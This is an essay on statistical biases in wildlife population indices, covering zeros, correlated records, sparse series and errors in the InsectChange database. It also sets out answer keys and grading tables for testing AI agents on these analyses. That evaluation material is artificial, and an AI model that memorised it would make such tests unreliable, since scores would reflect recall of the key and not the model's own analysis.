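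Now suppose that a population follows an additive random walk, gaining or losing a random number of animals each year, with gains and losses equally likely. The expected number of animals stays the same, but the expected logarithm falls, because losing 50 animals from 100 lowers the logarithm more than gaining 50 raises it. For small steps, the expected yearly change in the natural logarithm is roughly −σ²/(2N²), where σ² is the average squared step and N is the population size.

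Buschke and colleagues simulated this process in 2021, in *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index*. Toszogyova and colleagues repeated a version with 500 populations that each started at 50 animals and ran for 50 years. They drew the size of each step from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, so σ² is 12. The formula gives a fall of about 0.24% in the first year. At a constant rate, that would add up to about 11% over 50 years, but the real fall is larger because the formula gives a faster rate for smaller populations.

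The calculation supports the critics' view that the index should have fallen, as long as it is not read as the number of animals. But McRae and colleagues, who produce the index, concede a negative bias that the critics had denied, and they cite the critics' own discussion of the simulation as showing it.

Talis and Lynch responded to the simulation in 2023 with a comment titled *Capturing stochasticity properly is key to understanding the nuances of the Living Planet Index*, and Buschke's group replied. Toszogyova and colleagues cite both papers when they argue that fluctuations should be symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The mathematics supports the comment's title, since the index falls under one kind of randomness and stays level under another, but that doesn't make the additive walk unrealistic. If each animal leaves one successor on average, chance alone will bring more births than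 deaths in some years and fewer in others, and the expected logarithm of population size N falls by about 1/(2N) per generation. That is 1% for a population of 50 and 0.01% for a population of 5,000. Weather, by contrast, tends to raise or lower a whole population by some percentage, and limited food or space pulls populations back towards a usual level. All of these affect real populations, but nobody knows in what proportions for most of the database.

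Buschke and colleagues also found a problem in the smoothing step. The fitted curve tends to be inaccurate at both ends of a series, and Toszogyova and colleagues report that this inaccuracy alone caused a spurious 9.6% fall in the index.

### Series with very few counts

The program accepts series with only two counts, and these sparse series influence the result more than the outliers do. According to Our World in Data, leaving out series of under 10 years reduces the 2026 decline from 73% to 40%. The article describes this as a test of length in years, but its thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 are the ones Deinet and colleagues used in 2024 for the number of counts. When they excluded series covering less than 5 or 10 years, the index moved by only 7 and 4 percentage points respectively, so the 2026 test was probably also based on counts.

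Toszogyova and colleagues argue that counting errors bias the index downward. In their example, a population is stable at three animals, but one survey counts 3 and then 5, and another counts 3 and then 1. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 0.75, an apparent decline of 25%. A blog post that presents the work, *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, calls this effect more serious than the treatment of zeros.

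The illustration works only because the first count is correct in both surveys. If the first count is as error-prone as the second, a surveyor is just as likely to record 5 and then 3, or 1 and then 3. These two series have a geometric mean of 1.34, which exactly cancels the 0.75. The result for noise around a constant level applies to two counts as well as to fifty. Toszogyova and colleagues show this elsewhere in the same paper, where the index stays level in their simulation of counting errors around a stable mean.

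Counting errors can still bias the index if surveyors only start a series when the first count is high enough. For example, if they are equally likely to count 1, 3 or 5 animals but only start a series when they count at least 3, the first count is 3 or 5 and the second can be any of the three. On average the logarithm falls by 0.196, so the index drops to 0.64 although the population never changed. Toszogyova and colleagues mention that ecologists tend to study populations that are already established, but the database doesn't record why each study began, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens. Toszogyova and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Hébert and Gravel for a downward bias from uncertain data, so other mechanisms may exist.

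Another explanation is that sparse series come from places and species in worse condition. McRae and colleagues show that strict filtering would remove 79% of land populations from the Neotropics but only 18% from the Palearctic. Excluding every series with two counts would also discard a study of declining African raptors that covers 42 species. McRae and colleagues argue that weighting can't repair the loss if the heavily weighted regions have lost most of their data. They cite research on birds in which short samples of long series usually showed the right direction of change. Deinet and colleagues use the same research but warn that nobody has tested whether this holds for other groups.

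Both explanations predict that removing sparse series will make the decline shallower, so the size of that change doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would compare sparse and full series of the same species in the same region. Alternatively, one could take full series, delete all but two counts at random from each, and check whether the average trend shifts.

### The answer key

An agent given the Living Planet data and a question about wildlife trends should notice the following, however it was trained, and the tester can mark it wrong if it doesn't. The last column lists decisions an agent may make either way, as long as it reports them.

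| | What any agent should notice | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the result | An average proportional change isn't a share of animals lost | Geometric mean, total numbers, or the spread of separate trends |
| Zeros | The size of the constant is arbitrary, and zeros fall more often at the end of a series | Keep zeros, treat them as missing, or report extinctions separately |
| Thin groups | One population can carry the weight of a whole group | Whether to weight, and how finely to divide regions and groups |
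| Extreme populations | Removing only the steepest declines must raise the average | Whether to report one average or separate the clusters |
| Fluctuation | An additive random walk lowers the index while the expected number of animals stays constant | Which kind of fluctuation counts as "stable" |
| Sparse series | Excluding them shrinks the decline and removes mainly tropical data | The minimum number of counts |

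The answer key should also penalise errors that come from the critics. An agent that says counting errors alone are a proven cause of the decline, or that an index can't recover from an early fall, has probably repeated a published claim without checking it. The tester can check both claims with a short simulation.

The choices in the last column also tend to make the decline steeper. Storch and colleagues observe this effect from including sparse series, weighting poorly covered regions and keeping zeros. Excluding influential populations is an exception, at least for the viper. Each choice has a reasonable defence, so an agent can follow ZSL's method without making an error. But reporting the 73% decline with only its bootstrap interval is a mistake, because that interval suggests far more certainty than the reruns support.

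These decisions can even change whether the index shows a decline. After the critics' corrections, the index still declines with the published weights, but according to the blog post, it is indistinguishable from no average decrease without them. The answer key should therefore accept both "declining on average" and "no clear average change", but only from an agent that says which populations it averaged and how it weighted them. Another criticism, about correlated records, affects how certain either conclusion can be.

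## Correlated records and wrong expectations of "no change"

ZSL calculates its interval for the Living Planet Index by resampling species at random, which treats each species as independent evidence. But species' trends are often correlated. For example, one drought can reduce two kinds of duck that winter on the same marsh. An interval that ignores this correlation is too narrow, sometimes by a large factor.

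### A hundred series with the information of three

Suppose an analyst estimates a trend for each of n populations, and these trends have variance σ². If they are independent, their mean has variance σ²/n. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 100 series and a correlation of 0.3, the second bracket is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the naive standard error is about 5.5 times too small. The 100 series estimate the mean only as precisely as 100/30.7 ≈ 3.3 independent series would. Collecting more series hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent series can never exceed 1/ρ.

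An error this large can easily change a verdict. If the trends average −1.5% a year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the naive 95% interval runs from −2.5% to −0.5%, and the analyst reports a decline. The correct interval runs from −6.9% to +3.9%, which includes zero. In practice the analyst must also estimate σ from the same hundred series, which differ less from one another than independent series would because they share a component. On average this reduces the estimated variance to (1 − ρ)σ², which makes the naive standard error about 6.6 times too small.

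The formula assumes that the hundred populations are a sample from a wider set whose average the analyst wants to estimate. If the question is only about these hundred, and a drought reduced them all, then the drought's effect is part of the answer rather than an error. Much of the argument among ecologists over correlated records is about which of these two questions the analyst is asking.

### Three models for ten datasets

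Real correlations are less uniform than in the formula. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-independence in their reanalysis of ten abundance datasets. In hierarchical non-independence, several series belong to the same species, site or region. In correlative non-independence, resemblance fades with distance in time, space or ancestry, so a count is closer to last year's than to one from a decade ago, and trends are more alike in neighbouring sites and closely related species.

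Johnson and colleagues used the Living Planet data, the BioTIME collection of species surveys, the North American Breeding Bird Survey, four collections of fish counts, German vegetation plots, a European compilation and a dataset on large carnivores. Together these cover more than 30,000 populations of about 3,100 species. The team fitted three models to each dataset. The simplified versions below use y for the natural logarithm of a population's abundance in year t.

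1. Random intercept: y = a + u + bt + ε. The term u is the sum of random adjustments for the population, site, region, species and genus. Populations can therefore differ in size, but they all share one slope, b.
2. Random slope: y = (b + v)t + ε, after centring each population's years and log abundances on zero. The adjustments, v, now apply to the slope, so each population, site, region, species and genus can have its own trend around b.
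3. Correlated effect: y = (b + v + s + p)t + ε. The adjustment s is more similar for sites that are closer together, and p is more similar for species that share more of their evolutionary history. Each error also depends on the one before, ε(t) = φε(t − 1) + noise.

In all three models, b is the collective trend, the average rate of change that the researchers report. The random intercept model gives the narrowest uncertainty range for b because it uses every yearly count of every population as further evidence about one shared slope.

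| | Random intercept | Random slope | Correlated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the model understates uncertainty, relative to the correlated effect model (95% interval) | 26 (14–47) | 3.4 (1.8–6.2) | – |
| Datasets with a significant trend at 95% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Datasets with a significant trend at 50% | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Average error in predicting a withheld final count | 24.4% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
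| Average error in predicting a withheld population's trend | not tested | 28.9% | 18.3% |

A factor of 26 is plausible. The formula for equal correlations gives it for about 2,250 series at ρ = 0.3, and the ten datasets average about 3,000 populations each.

The choice of model also changed some of the estimates. In the Living Planet data, the random intercept model estimated a decline, the random slope model a roughly flat trend, and the correlated effect model a steep but very uncertain decline. An agent that only widens a narrow interval could therefore still centre it on the wrong value.

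Adding terms to a model can widen its intervals even when the terms describe nothing real. Johnson and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their wider intervals, because uncertainty grew most where the correlated terms accounted for much of the variation. But that relationship was estimated from only ten datasets, and its 95% interval includes zero (−0.19 to 2.21), so it is inconclusive by the standard they apply to wildlife trends.

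The predictions are better evidence that the correlations are real. The team removed the last count from half of the series in each dataset and used each model to predict it. They then removed one whole population at a time, 50 times per dataset, and predicted its trend from the rest. The correlated effect model predicted better than the random slope model in nine of ten datasets on the first task and in eight on the second. This would be very unlikely if data on neighbouring populations and related species didn't help predict one another.

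But the improvement is modest. The error percentages apply to logarithms, so for a population of 100 animals, a 16% error means being wrong by a factor of about two. The trend test also slightly favours the correlated effect model, because the team took the "true" trends from a simplified version of it and withheld only populations with clear trends. The stated gain of 1.35 times on that test doesn't match the ratio of the average errors, which is about 1.6.

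Johnson and colleagues warn against reading the zero in the table as good news. The data can't distinguish between a rise in average abundance and a fall far larger than anyone has supposed. An agent therefore replaces the old error with a new one if it fits the most careful model and then writes "wildlife populations are stable".

### How often human analysts allow for correlation

To find out what ecologists usually do, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and methods for estimating average abundance trends across several species or sites. Only 3 of the 44 (7%) allowed for spatial correlation, 6 (14%) for correlation between related species and 14 (32%) for correlation over time. None allowed for all three. Nearly all used a version of the random intercept or random slope model.

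Testers can use these percentages as a human baseline. An agent that allows for correlation over time in about a third of its runs does roughly as well as published ecologists. A much lower rate would mean that the agent adds a weakness of its own, and a much higher rate would mean that it has learned a practice missing from most of the literature.

The base rate is only approximate. Even if the 44 studies were a random sample, 3 out of 44 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 18%. The sample wasn't random, because 28 of the studies came from a search of prominent journals and the researchers already knew of the other 16. Some of the studies may also have covered one species at many sites, where there is no ancestry to model, so the 14% rate probably makes ecologists look more careless than they were. The tester should calculate an agent's rate only on tasks where that kind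 of correlation matters.

### A better interval or a different average

In *When does modelling dependence change the target of biodiversity indicators?* (June 2026), Pescott, a statistical ecologist at the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, questioned whether the correlated effect model still measures what readers think it does. Pescott accepts that ignoring correlation understates uncertainty. But he objects that b in such a model is the centre of an assumed distribution of trends, whereas users of an index like the Living Planet Index expect an average over the monitored populations with known weights.

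A small example shows how much the two can differ. Nine populations live in one valley, and their trends have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. A tenth lives far away and is independent. The nine each fall by 2% a year and the tenth rises by 2%, so the plain average is −1.6%. A model that accounts for the correlations treats the nine as barely more informative than a single population. Its most precise estimate of a shared underlying trend gives the distant population 48% of the weight, which brings the result to −0.1%. The decline almost disappears because the weights changed, not because the uncertainty widened. The plain average is the right answer to what happened to these ten populations, but −0.1% is better for someone who regards the valley as one sample from a larger world.

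Defenders of the model could reply that it estimates the same panel average more efficiently by borrowing information from neighbours and relatives. Pescott considers this defensible in principle but unproven. Proving it would require stating the estimand and weights, showing how b relates to them, and testing for bias and whether the intervals contain the right value as often as they should. Predicting withheld counts well does none of this. One remedy is to fit the correlated model, take its estimated trend for each population, and average those trends using declared weights.

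The objection is sound, but it doesn't favor the simpler models, because their slopes aren't plain averages either. In a random intercept model, a population's influence on b grows roughly with the cube of the length of its series, because a long series gives a much more precise slope than a short one. With the same scatter around the line, a population with 40 annual counts gets about 65 times the weight of one with 10. An analyst who switches from that model to the correlated one replaces one unstated weighting with another.

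How much the objection weakens the result of zero significant trends depends on what the result is used to claim. For a claim about the monitored populations alone, the correlated model's interval is probably too wide, since it includes uncertainty about species and places that were not monitored. But people usually cite these indices as evidence about wildlife in general. In *How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring*, Boyd (2026) distinguishes the ideal indicator, which would come from sampling every species and site within the scope of a conservation target, from the one calculated from the available sample. The difference between them is sampling error, and an interval for wildlife in general has to account for it.

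No model of correlation can fully make up for the fact that the monitored places aren't a random sample. Pescott's October revision, *When does modelling dependence change the interpretation of biodiversity indicators?*, adds that broader claims need a separate assessment of bias when nobody can check them against the truth. Filtering makes the problem worse. Johnson and colleagues dropped every series with a zero or a gap, and in eight of the ten datasets they also dropped the shorter half of the series. They did this to compare models, not to estimate a global trend, but an agent that copied their script to answer a question about wildlife would apply the same filter. *Revealing hidden sources of uncertainty in biodiversity trend assessments* (Wilkes, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) used simulations with known trends and found that data filtering and biased collection both made trend estimates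 markedly less accurate.

### Hundreds of plots and ten summers

A dispute over German insects involves the same disagreement about the target. In 2019 Sebastian Seibold and colleagues reported in *Nature* that arthropods, which include insects and spiders, had declined by as much as 78% in grasslands and forests in three regions of Germany. They sampled 150 grassland plots and 140 forest plots between 2008 and 2017, though only 30 of the forest plots every year. They tested biomass, abundance and number of species in each habitat and found five significant declines in six tests. Their models allowed for lasting differences between plots and adjusted for weather and land use.

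A warm spring can raise numbers in every plot at once, so 150 plots in one year are not 150 independent measurements of that year. Daskalova, Phillimore and Myers-Smith (2020), in *Accounting for year effects and sampling error in temporal analyses*, added a random intercept for each year, which lets all plots be high or low together. For grassland biomass, this barely changed the slope on the logarithmic scale (−0.089 without the intercept, −0.091 with it), but the standard error rose from 0.009 to 0.049 and the decline was no longer significant (p = 0.10).

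More plots would hardly have reduced the uncertainty in the slope, because almost all of it comes from variation between years. In the model with the year term, the estimated variance between years is 0.192. Over ten consecutive years, this variance alone gives the slope a standard error of √(0.192/82.5) = 0.048, where 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the years from their midpoint. Only more years of sampling, or measurements that explain why some years are better than others, would reduce this uncertainty.

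Daskalova and colleagues report that four of the five declines lost significance in this way. Their tables support that count for the models that include weather and land use. In the simpler models, only three lost significance, because the declines in grassland abundance and in the number of forest species remained significant. A tester who writes the answer key from the summary alone would mark a correct reanalysis based on the simpler models wrong.

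*Nature* considered the comment for nine months and decided not to publish the exchange, which appeared in another journal in 2021. Seibold, Hothorn and colleagues reject the year term in their reply, *Insights from regional and short-term biodiversity monitoring datasets are valuable*. The term assumes that successive years are independent, whereas this year's insects are the offspring of last year's. It can also absorb a real decline that doesn't follow a straight line. They prefer to adjust for temperature and rainfall directly, and they report that their models fit better.

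Their point about successive years is correct but doesn't justify leaving out the year term. The uncertainty is larger than Daskalova and colleagues calculated if good years tend to follow good years, but it may be smaller if crowding in a good year leads to a poor one. Either way, the remedy is a year term that allows for correlation between years. Adjusting for weather doesn't replace the year term, since Daskalova and colleagues found considerable variation between years even with weather and land-use variables in the model.

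Seibold and colleagues also compared each year with the next. Arthropod numbers in grasslands fell from 2008 to 2009 and again from 2009 to 2010, so the unusually rich first year wasn't solely responsible for the decline. In forests, biomass and species numbers fell later. This is good evidence that these plots held fewer arthropods in later years. But ten years of data cover only one decade, so they can't show whether the fall exceeds the ordinary variation between decades. The data support the claim that arthropods in these plots were scarcer in 2017 than in 2008 much better than the claim that arthropods in German grasslands are in long-term decline.

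Daskalova and colleagues then overreached in the opposite direction when they concluded from 640 invertebrate series from around the world that there was no evidence of decline on average. But in their own models, the abundance of land insects in the data of van Klink and colleagues falls by about 1.4% a year, with an interval that excludes zero, and the biomass of freshwater invertebrates in BioTIME also falls. They concede that their intervals allow for average declines of 1% to 6% a year, which would be very severe.

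Later papers can repeat a disputed result without mentioning the dispute. *Insect decline in forests depends on species’ traits*, a study from the same German monitoring project, mentions the earlier finding of a decline as background and then looks for its causes. If a language model is trained on such papers, its training data will mention the decline more often than the objection to it.

### When zero is the wrong baseline

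Correlation over time can also mislead an analyst about what to expect when nothing is wrong. Most studies of species richness test the slope against zero, but Kuczynski and colleagues dispute that baseline. They argue that a few individuals are enough to found a new population, while a common species in decline may take many generations to disappear, and that this imbalance lasts as long as the environment keeps changing.

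They examined 3,036 series of European river fish and 4,317 of North American birds, and richness rose on average in both. They measured the imbalance between colonisations and extinctions with the index (C − E)/(C + E), where C and E are their cumulative numbers. The index averaged 0.17 for fish, or about 117 colonisations for every 83 extinctions, and 0.11 for birds.

The meaning of the fish trend then depended on what it was compared with. When the researchers shuffled the years of each series at random, the expected trend was zero. But shuffling lets a species jump from absent to abundant and back, which real populations don't do. An agent that runs a permutation test by shuffling years makes the same unrealistic assumption, which is easy to miss because the method looks rigorous.

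For a more realistic comparison, the researchers simulated communities in which each absent species arrives at rate c and each present species disappears at rate e. The number of species S, out of a pool of P, changes as

dS/dt = c(P − S) − eS,

and settles at cP/(c + e). The simulated fish communities gained species slowly even though the two rates were equal.

That gain supports the argument less than it appears to. With equal rates, a community settles at half the species in the pool, but Kuczynski and colleagues started their simulations from the richness of real communities. In a pool of 30 species, with both rates at 0.05 a year and no change in the environment, a community that starts with 10 species will have about 13 on average after ten years, while one that starts with 20 will have about 17. The simulated gain may therefore only mean that the fish communities started with fewer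 than half the species in their pools. The model also doesn't track abundance, so it can't represent a common species that persists while it declines.

Early arrivals and late extinctions remain a plausible explanation, but the simulations don't test it. They do show that the expected trend depends on where a community starts and how fast its species turn over, and that it can be positive, zero or negative. An agent therefore has no support for assuming a baseline of zero and reading a flat line as "no loss", or for assuming a positive baseline and reading every flat line as a hidden loss. It could instead report arrivals and disappearances separately, since a community that replaces a third of its species has changed a great deal even if the total is constant.

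### Trends from too few years

Many series are too short to reveal a trend. Cortés-Guzmán, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Robust estimates of biodiversity change require high-resolution time series*, measured how missing years affect trend estimates. They used river invertebrate records from 1,353 sites in 18 European countries, each nearly annual and at least ten years long. They deleted years from the records, recalculated the trend at each site and compared it with the trend from the complete record. They counted the direction as matching if both trends had the same sign, and the magnitude as matching if the new trend was within one standard error of the original.

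| Data kept | Sites with matching direction | Sites with matching magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Every second year | 87% | 78% |
| Every sixth year | 73% | 39% |
| Nine of the first ten years | 88% | 86% |
| Two of the first ten years | 52% | 8% |

A trend from two years of data is almost worthless for a single site, because it is little better at identifying the direction of change than guessing, which would be right at about half of the sites. The two-year estimates of change in abundance were wrong by an average of 39 percentage points a year, while the ten-year trends averaged about 1.6% a year. Sampling less often distorted the trends less than stopping early, because it still covers both ends of the period.

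Cortés-Guzmán and colleagues also compared two real monitoring datasets at 485 pairs of sites, on average three metres apart. One dataset had about seven years of data per site and the other fewer than three. The trends in ecological quality agreed in direction at 53% of the pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and in magnitude at 12%. The 12% is poor, but the magnitude test is strict, because even two independent estimates of equal precision would land within one standard error of each other only about 52% of the time.

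The researchers conclude that sparse data can still reliably show the overall direction of change. That holds for moderate gaps, as long as the errors at different sites are independent and cancel in the average. If the short series all cover the same few unusual summers, they share an error that adding sites won't remove. The researchers left correlation between successive years out of their models because a test detected it at only 7% to 9% of sites. With ten or fifteen counts per site, such a test will miss most moderate correlation. An agent can easily do the same, testing a short series for correlation, finding none and treating the counts as independent.

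### What to mark right and wrong

The answer key for correlated records has to pair each claim an agent makes with the evidence it requires, because a calculation that is right for the monitored populations can be wrong for wildlife in general.

| | Mark wrong | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Many series from one region or from related species | An interval for wildlife in general that treats the series as independent | A reasonable model of the correlation, or a claim confined to the monitored populations |
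| Many plots but few years | A long-term trend whose standard error ignores variation between years | Year effects, independent or correlated, or a plain comparison of the years sampled |
| An interval that includes zero | "Populations are stable" | "Inconclusive", with the largest decline and increase the interval allows |
| The slope from a correlated model | Presenting it as the average of the monitored populations without showing that it is | A slope described as a model-based mean, or fitted trends averaged under stated weights |
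| Flat species richness | "No species have been lost", or a hidden loss taken for granted | A stated baseline, or arrivals and disappearances reported separately |
| Two or three years of data | An annual rate of change for a single site | A statement that the series is too short |

The tester should give separate marks for handling correlation over time, in space and between related species, and compare the agent's rates with the human rates of 32%, 7% and 14%. An agent shouldn't earn a mark for reporting a non-significant test for correlation in a short series. It can use a different model of correlation from Johnson and colleagues without losing a mark, provided its intervals contain the true trend in simulated data about as often as they should.

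## Errors in the data themselves: the InsectChange database

An analyst who handles zeros, weights and correlated records correctly can still report a false trend if the data file doesn't match what the observers recorded. InsectChange, the database behind a 2020 paper in *Science* on insect numbers, contains such mismatches. Its critics found most of the errors by comparing the database with the original studies, one at a time.

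### From the 2020 paper to the 2026 notice

Van Klink and colleagues combined 166 long-term surveys from 1,676 sites in 41 countries. Their model let the trend differ between studies, areas and sites, and estimated an average change of −0.92% a year on land and +1.08% a year in fresh water. The freshwater figure depended heavily on a few surveys. Without 14 outlying datasets, the increase fell to 0.34% a year, while the decline on land fell to 0.66% a year and still had strong statistical support. They report this test in the paper and caution that the surveys include too few heavily farmed and built-up places.

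Desquilbet and the other critics went through all 166 studies and reported problems in 113, including all 14 outliers. They examined the outliers with particular care, which may partly explain why they found problems in every one. In one outlier, the original file used the number 101 to mark 81 missing values, and van Klink's team read each as a count of 101 insects. The team published an erratum in October 2020, two months before the comment appeared. Gaume described the erratum to Retraction Watch as "minimalist".

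A group of freshwater ecologists led by Sonja Jähnig objected in *Revisiting global trends in freshwater insect biodiversity* (2021) that total numbers can rise while tolerant species replace sensitive ones. Van Klink, Bowler and colleagues (2021) replied under the same title that they had never claimed a global increase, only an average increase in the available data. This narrower claim avoids the objection that the surveys are unrepresentative, but it can still be false if the surveys counted animals other than insects.

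In 2021 van Klink and colleagues published the database itself in the journal *Ecology*, with 1,668 time series from 165 studies. In 2024 Gaume and Desquilbet reported 553 problems in this corrected version. The problems fall into 17 types and affect 161 of the 165 datasets.

When *Science* attached its expression of concern in January 2026, a representative told Retraction Watch that the goal was to make sure people use the most up-to-date version. But according to Gaume and Desquilbet (2026), the 2023 update still contains the problematic freshwater datasets, and the 2025 version removed only three datasets. So an agent that finds the notice and downloads the newest file may repeat the freshwater error.

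### How the records went wrong

Shellfish entered the data as insects because many freshwater studies count or weigh everything that lives on the bottom. Of the 62 freshwater datasets, 28 include worms, molluscs, crustaceans or other non-insects. In the lake in Kazakhstan, shellfish came to make up 95% of the biomass. Total biomass was then twenty times insect biomass, so it could have grown twentyfold even if insect biomass had not changed.

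The data for the Kama Reservoir in Russia have the same problem, and they also include the insects from 2003 to 2013 twice. One series covers the whole bottom-dwelling community, including invasive molluscs, from 1955 to 2013. Three more series cover mainly insects in separate sections of the reservoir from 2003 onwards.

In the seven datasets where Gaume could separate out the insects, removing the other animals reversed the trend in seven of 21 plots. The biomass trend changed from about +3.3% a year to an uncertain −2.8%. The trend in numbers of individuals was slightly negative with the other animals included and a little less negative without them. Since 54 freshwater datasets record numbers and only 24 record biomass, the inclusion of other animals may not account for the published increase on its own.

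One of the simpler errors is in a dataset on bottom-dwelling invertebrates from Piedmont. It has only two records, and Gaume shows that someone entered them in reverse, which turned a decrease into an increase. Two swapped values might have looked odd in a longer series, but a straight line always fits two points, so nothing in this dataset looks wrong.

Researchers studying Brazilian dung beetles sampled more in later years, and the database added up their catches when it should have averaged them. Suppose 10 traps catch 20 beetles each in the first survey, and 40 traps catch 10 each in the last. The catch per trap halves, but the total doubles from 200 to 400. Gaume found 18 datasets with an uncorrected change in sampling effort or method.

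Other sites were likely to gain insects because of what people had done there. In one experiment in the database, researchers replanted a rubble dump, and in another they put out artificial nests. A series that begins on bare rubble is almost certain to rise. Gaume judged that conditions favoured an increase in 42 of the 88 datasets from experiments or strongly disturbed places, and a decrease in nine. BBC Science Focus wrongly reported that most of the datasets came from rewilding and restoration projects. The 42 are only a quarter of the database's 165 datasets, and in six freshwater studies the expected increase came from pollution. An agent that searches the web could pick up this exaggeration along with the valid criticism.

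The cropland errors affect only the explanation of the trends. Van Klink and colleagues found that land insects declined less where there was more cropland within a few hundred metres. They took the cropland figures from a satellite map, using a square of nine cells around each site's coordinates. On the Hullenzand heath in the Netherlands, the map classed eight of the nine cells as cropland, or 89%, although the true share was at most about 2%. Two plots in the Cairngorms in Scotland have the coordinates of Snowdon in Wales, 450 km away.

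The database lists cropland near 499 land plots, but 252 of them had none. With that many errors, the comparison can't show how farming affects insects. The critics haven't repeated it with correct figures, so they haven't shown that farming caused the declines either. Wrong coordinates explain only 18% of the bad cropland figures. Most of the others come from the satellite map, which mislabels heath, grassland and even golf courses as cropland. An agent that checked only the coordinates would miss these map errors.

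### One halving in four units

The 1 that van Klink and colleagues added before taking logarithms matters far more for some series than for others, because values in the database range from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁶. Suppose the insects in a meadow fall from 0.4 to 0.2 grams per square metre. The true change in the logarithm is −0.301 in any unit. After adding 1, the analysis treats the ratio of the two values as (x₂ + 1) / (x₁ + 1), which depends on the unit:

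| Unit | First value | Last value | Change in log₁₀(x + 1) | Apparent decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milligrams per square metre | 400 | 200 | −0.300 | 49.9% |
| Kilograms per hectare | 4 | 2 | −0.222 | 40% |
| Grams per square metre | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.067 | 14% |
| Kilograms per square metre | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | −0.00009 | 0.02% |

For large values, the added 1 hardly matters and the slope measures proportional change, as intended. For values far below 1, log₁₀(x + 1) is roughly 0.43x, so the slope measures absolute change in the record's own unit.

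The error shrinks both increases and decreases, so its effect on an average depends on which series have the small numbers. If one meadow falls from 0.4 to 0.2 grams and another rises from 200 to 400 milligrams, the two changes should cancel. With the added 1, they average +0.117, an apparent increase of 31%.

Nobody has shown how far this distorts the published averages. Gaume and Desquilbet say that this alone invalidates the global estimates, but they haven't recalculated them. In 130 of the 166 original surveys, the only measure is the number of individuals, and the distortion is small when counts are large. A halving from 100 to 50 appears as a 49.5% decline, while a halving from 2 to 1 appears as a 33% decline.

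An agent can detect this error without knowing anything about insects. It can multiply one series by 1,000 and refit the model. If the estimated slope changes, the method depends on the unit. Series without zeros need no added constant. For series with zeros, the agent could add a fixed share of each series' mean, as the Living Planet Index does, so that the unit cancels out.

### What the original studies can settle

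Van Klink says most of the exchange has been about inclusion criteria. That may be true of the correspondence, but the critics' list also includes plain errors, such as wrong counts and animals counted twice. He also complains that the critics have never defined an experiment or a disturbance, or said which data they would accept. Gaume, one of the critics, partly answered this with suggestions to use only the untreated plots from controlled experiments and to weight types of disturbance by how common they are. Neither suggestion is a rule that someone else could apply to all 165 datasets.

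His best argument is still the lack of a counter-analysis. Massol (2024), the editor who handled the 2024 critique, had similarly told the critics that a badly curated database will probably give bad results, but that only a new analysis can disprove the old ones. The critics agreed that they had not formally disproved anything, and they changed "fully undermine" to "call into question" in their conclusion. They argued that a meaningful reanalysis would require rebuilding the database, and that this was its creators' job. In *Why we need to clean the Augean stables of ecology*, Massol (2024) still judged the database unlikely to support most of the original claims about insect trends.

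A partial reanalysis wouldn't need the two sides to agree on inclusion. Someone could correct the counts and sampling effort, remove non-insects where the sources allow it, replace the log(x + 1) step, and keep every disputed site. The result would show how much of the freshwater increase comes from mistakes that the original studies can settle. It would leave the choices in the last column open:

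| Problem | Datasets affected | What the original studies can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts | 25 | The correct numbers | How much the corrections change the global trend |
| Non-insects | 35 | Which animals the researchers counted | The insect trend, where the source gives only totals |
| Changed effort or method | 18 | What changed, and when | Whether to join the two parts of the series |
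| Experiments and disturbances | 88 | What happened at the site | Whether the site belongs in a global average |
| Wrong cropland figures | 51 of 103 on land | Often, whether crops grew near the plot | Whether farming reduces insect numbers |

Van Klink says his team's 2024 paper excluded the experimental plots, which also seems to conflict with the critics' account. The critics say the database behind that paper still has sites from five of the 14 controlled experiments, including the rubble dump and the artificial nests. Both statements could be true if the team dropped those plots during the analysis, so a tester should check the paper's code before putting either one in the answer key.

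### What an agent can see in the tables

The database's own guide, *Detailed description of column headers of all tables*, lists seven columns for the yearly data: the study, the plot, whether the value is abundance or biomass, the time of year, the layer of habitat, the year and the value. None of them gives the unit or the number of traps in that year. A separate table describes the sampling methods, but according to the guide, the original publications often don't make the number of replicates clear. Another column is meant for experimental treatments, but Gaume found that the database omitted the experiment or disturbance for 61 of the 88 datasets that had one.

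Better statistics can't recover information missing from the file. Even a model that handles every correlation correctly will estimate a trend with the wrong sign from the reversed pair from Piedmont. The agent has to open the original studies, test whether the values are plausible, or state that it hasn't checked them.

Some warning signs are visible without the sources:

- One exact value recurs many times, like the 81 counts of 101.
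- A series has only two records, as in 22 of the datasets.
- Values jump tenfold or more between surveys, which may mean a new unit or method.
- Biomass rises much faster than the number of individuals at the same site, as it would if heavy shellfish were spreading.
- The label for the animal group is broader than "insects".
- Two series from one place move together, or one is the average of several others.
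- Plots with different place names share the same coordinates.
- The land cover conflicts with the site's description, as with a heath that is supposedly 89% cropland.
- A plot description mentions fire, restoration, a new reservoir or a treatment.
- One study supplies a large share of the sites. In the 2020 data, a single Swedish dataset provided 43% of the freshwater sites.

None of these warning signs proves an error. Insect numbers can jump tenfold in a good year. An agent should check each suspicious series against its source, because deleting them all would introduce a new bias.

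Comparing the file with a second database can miss errors that both share. The University of Montpellier's *Insect Decline*, a statement about the critique, mentions wrong counts that passed from one database to another. Gaume traced errors in 11 datasets to two older collections, the Global Population Dynamics Database and BioTIME. An agent that compared those records with the older collections would find that they matched, and could wrongly conclude that they were correct.

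Reading all 165 studies is a lot of work, and the critics needed help translating Russian articles and a Swedish database. A language model can read both languages, but it may not have access to every paper, and some of the raw data are private. An agent can instead take a random sample of datasets and compare every count with the source. A sample of ten has an 82% chance of including at least one of the 25 datasets with wrong counts, and a sample of twenty has a 97% chance. The agent should also check the series that influence the average most, since 14 outliers accounted for about two-thirds of the estimated freshwater increase.

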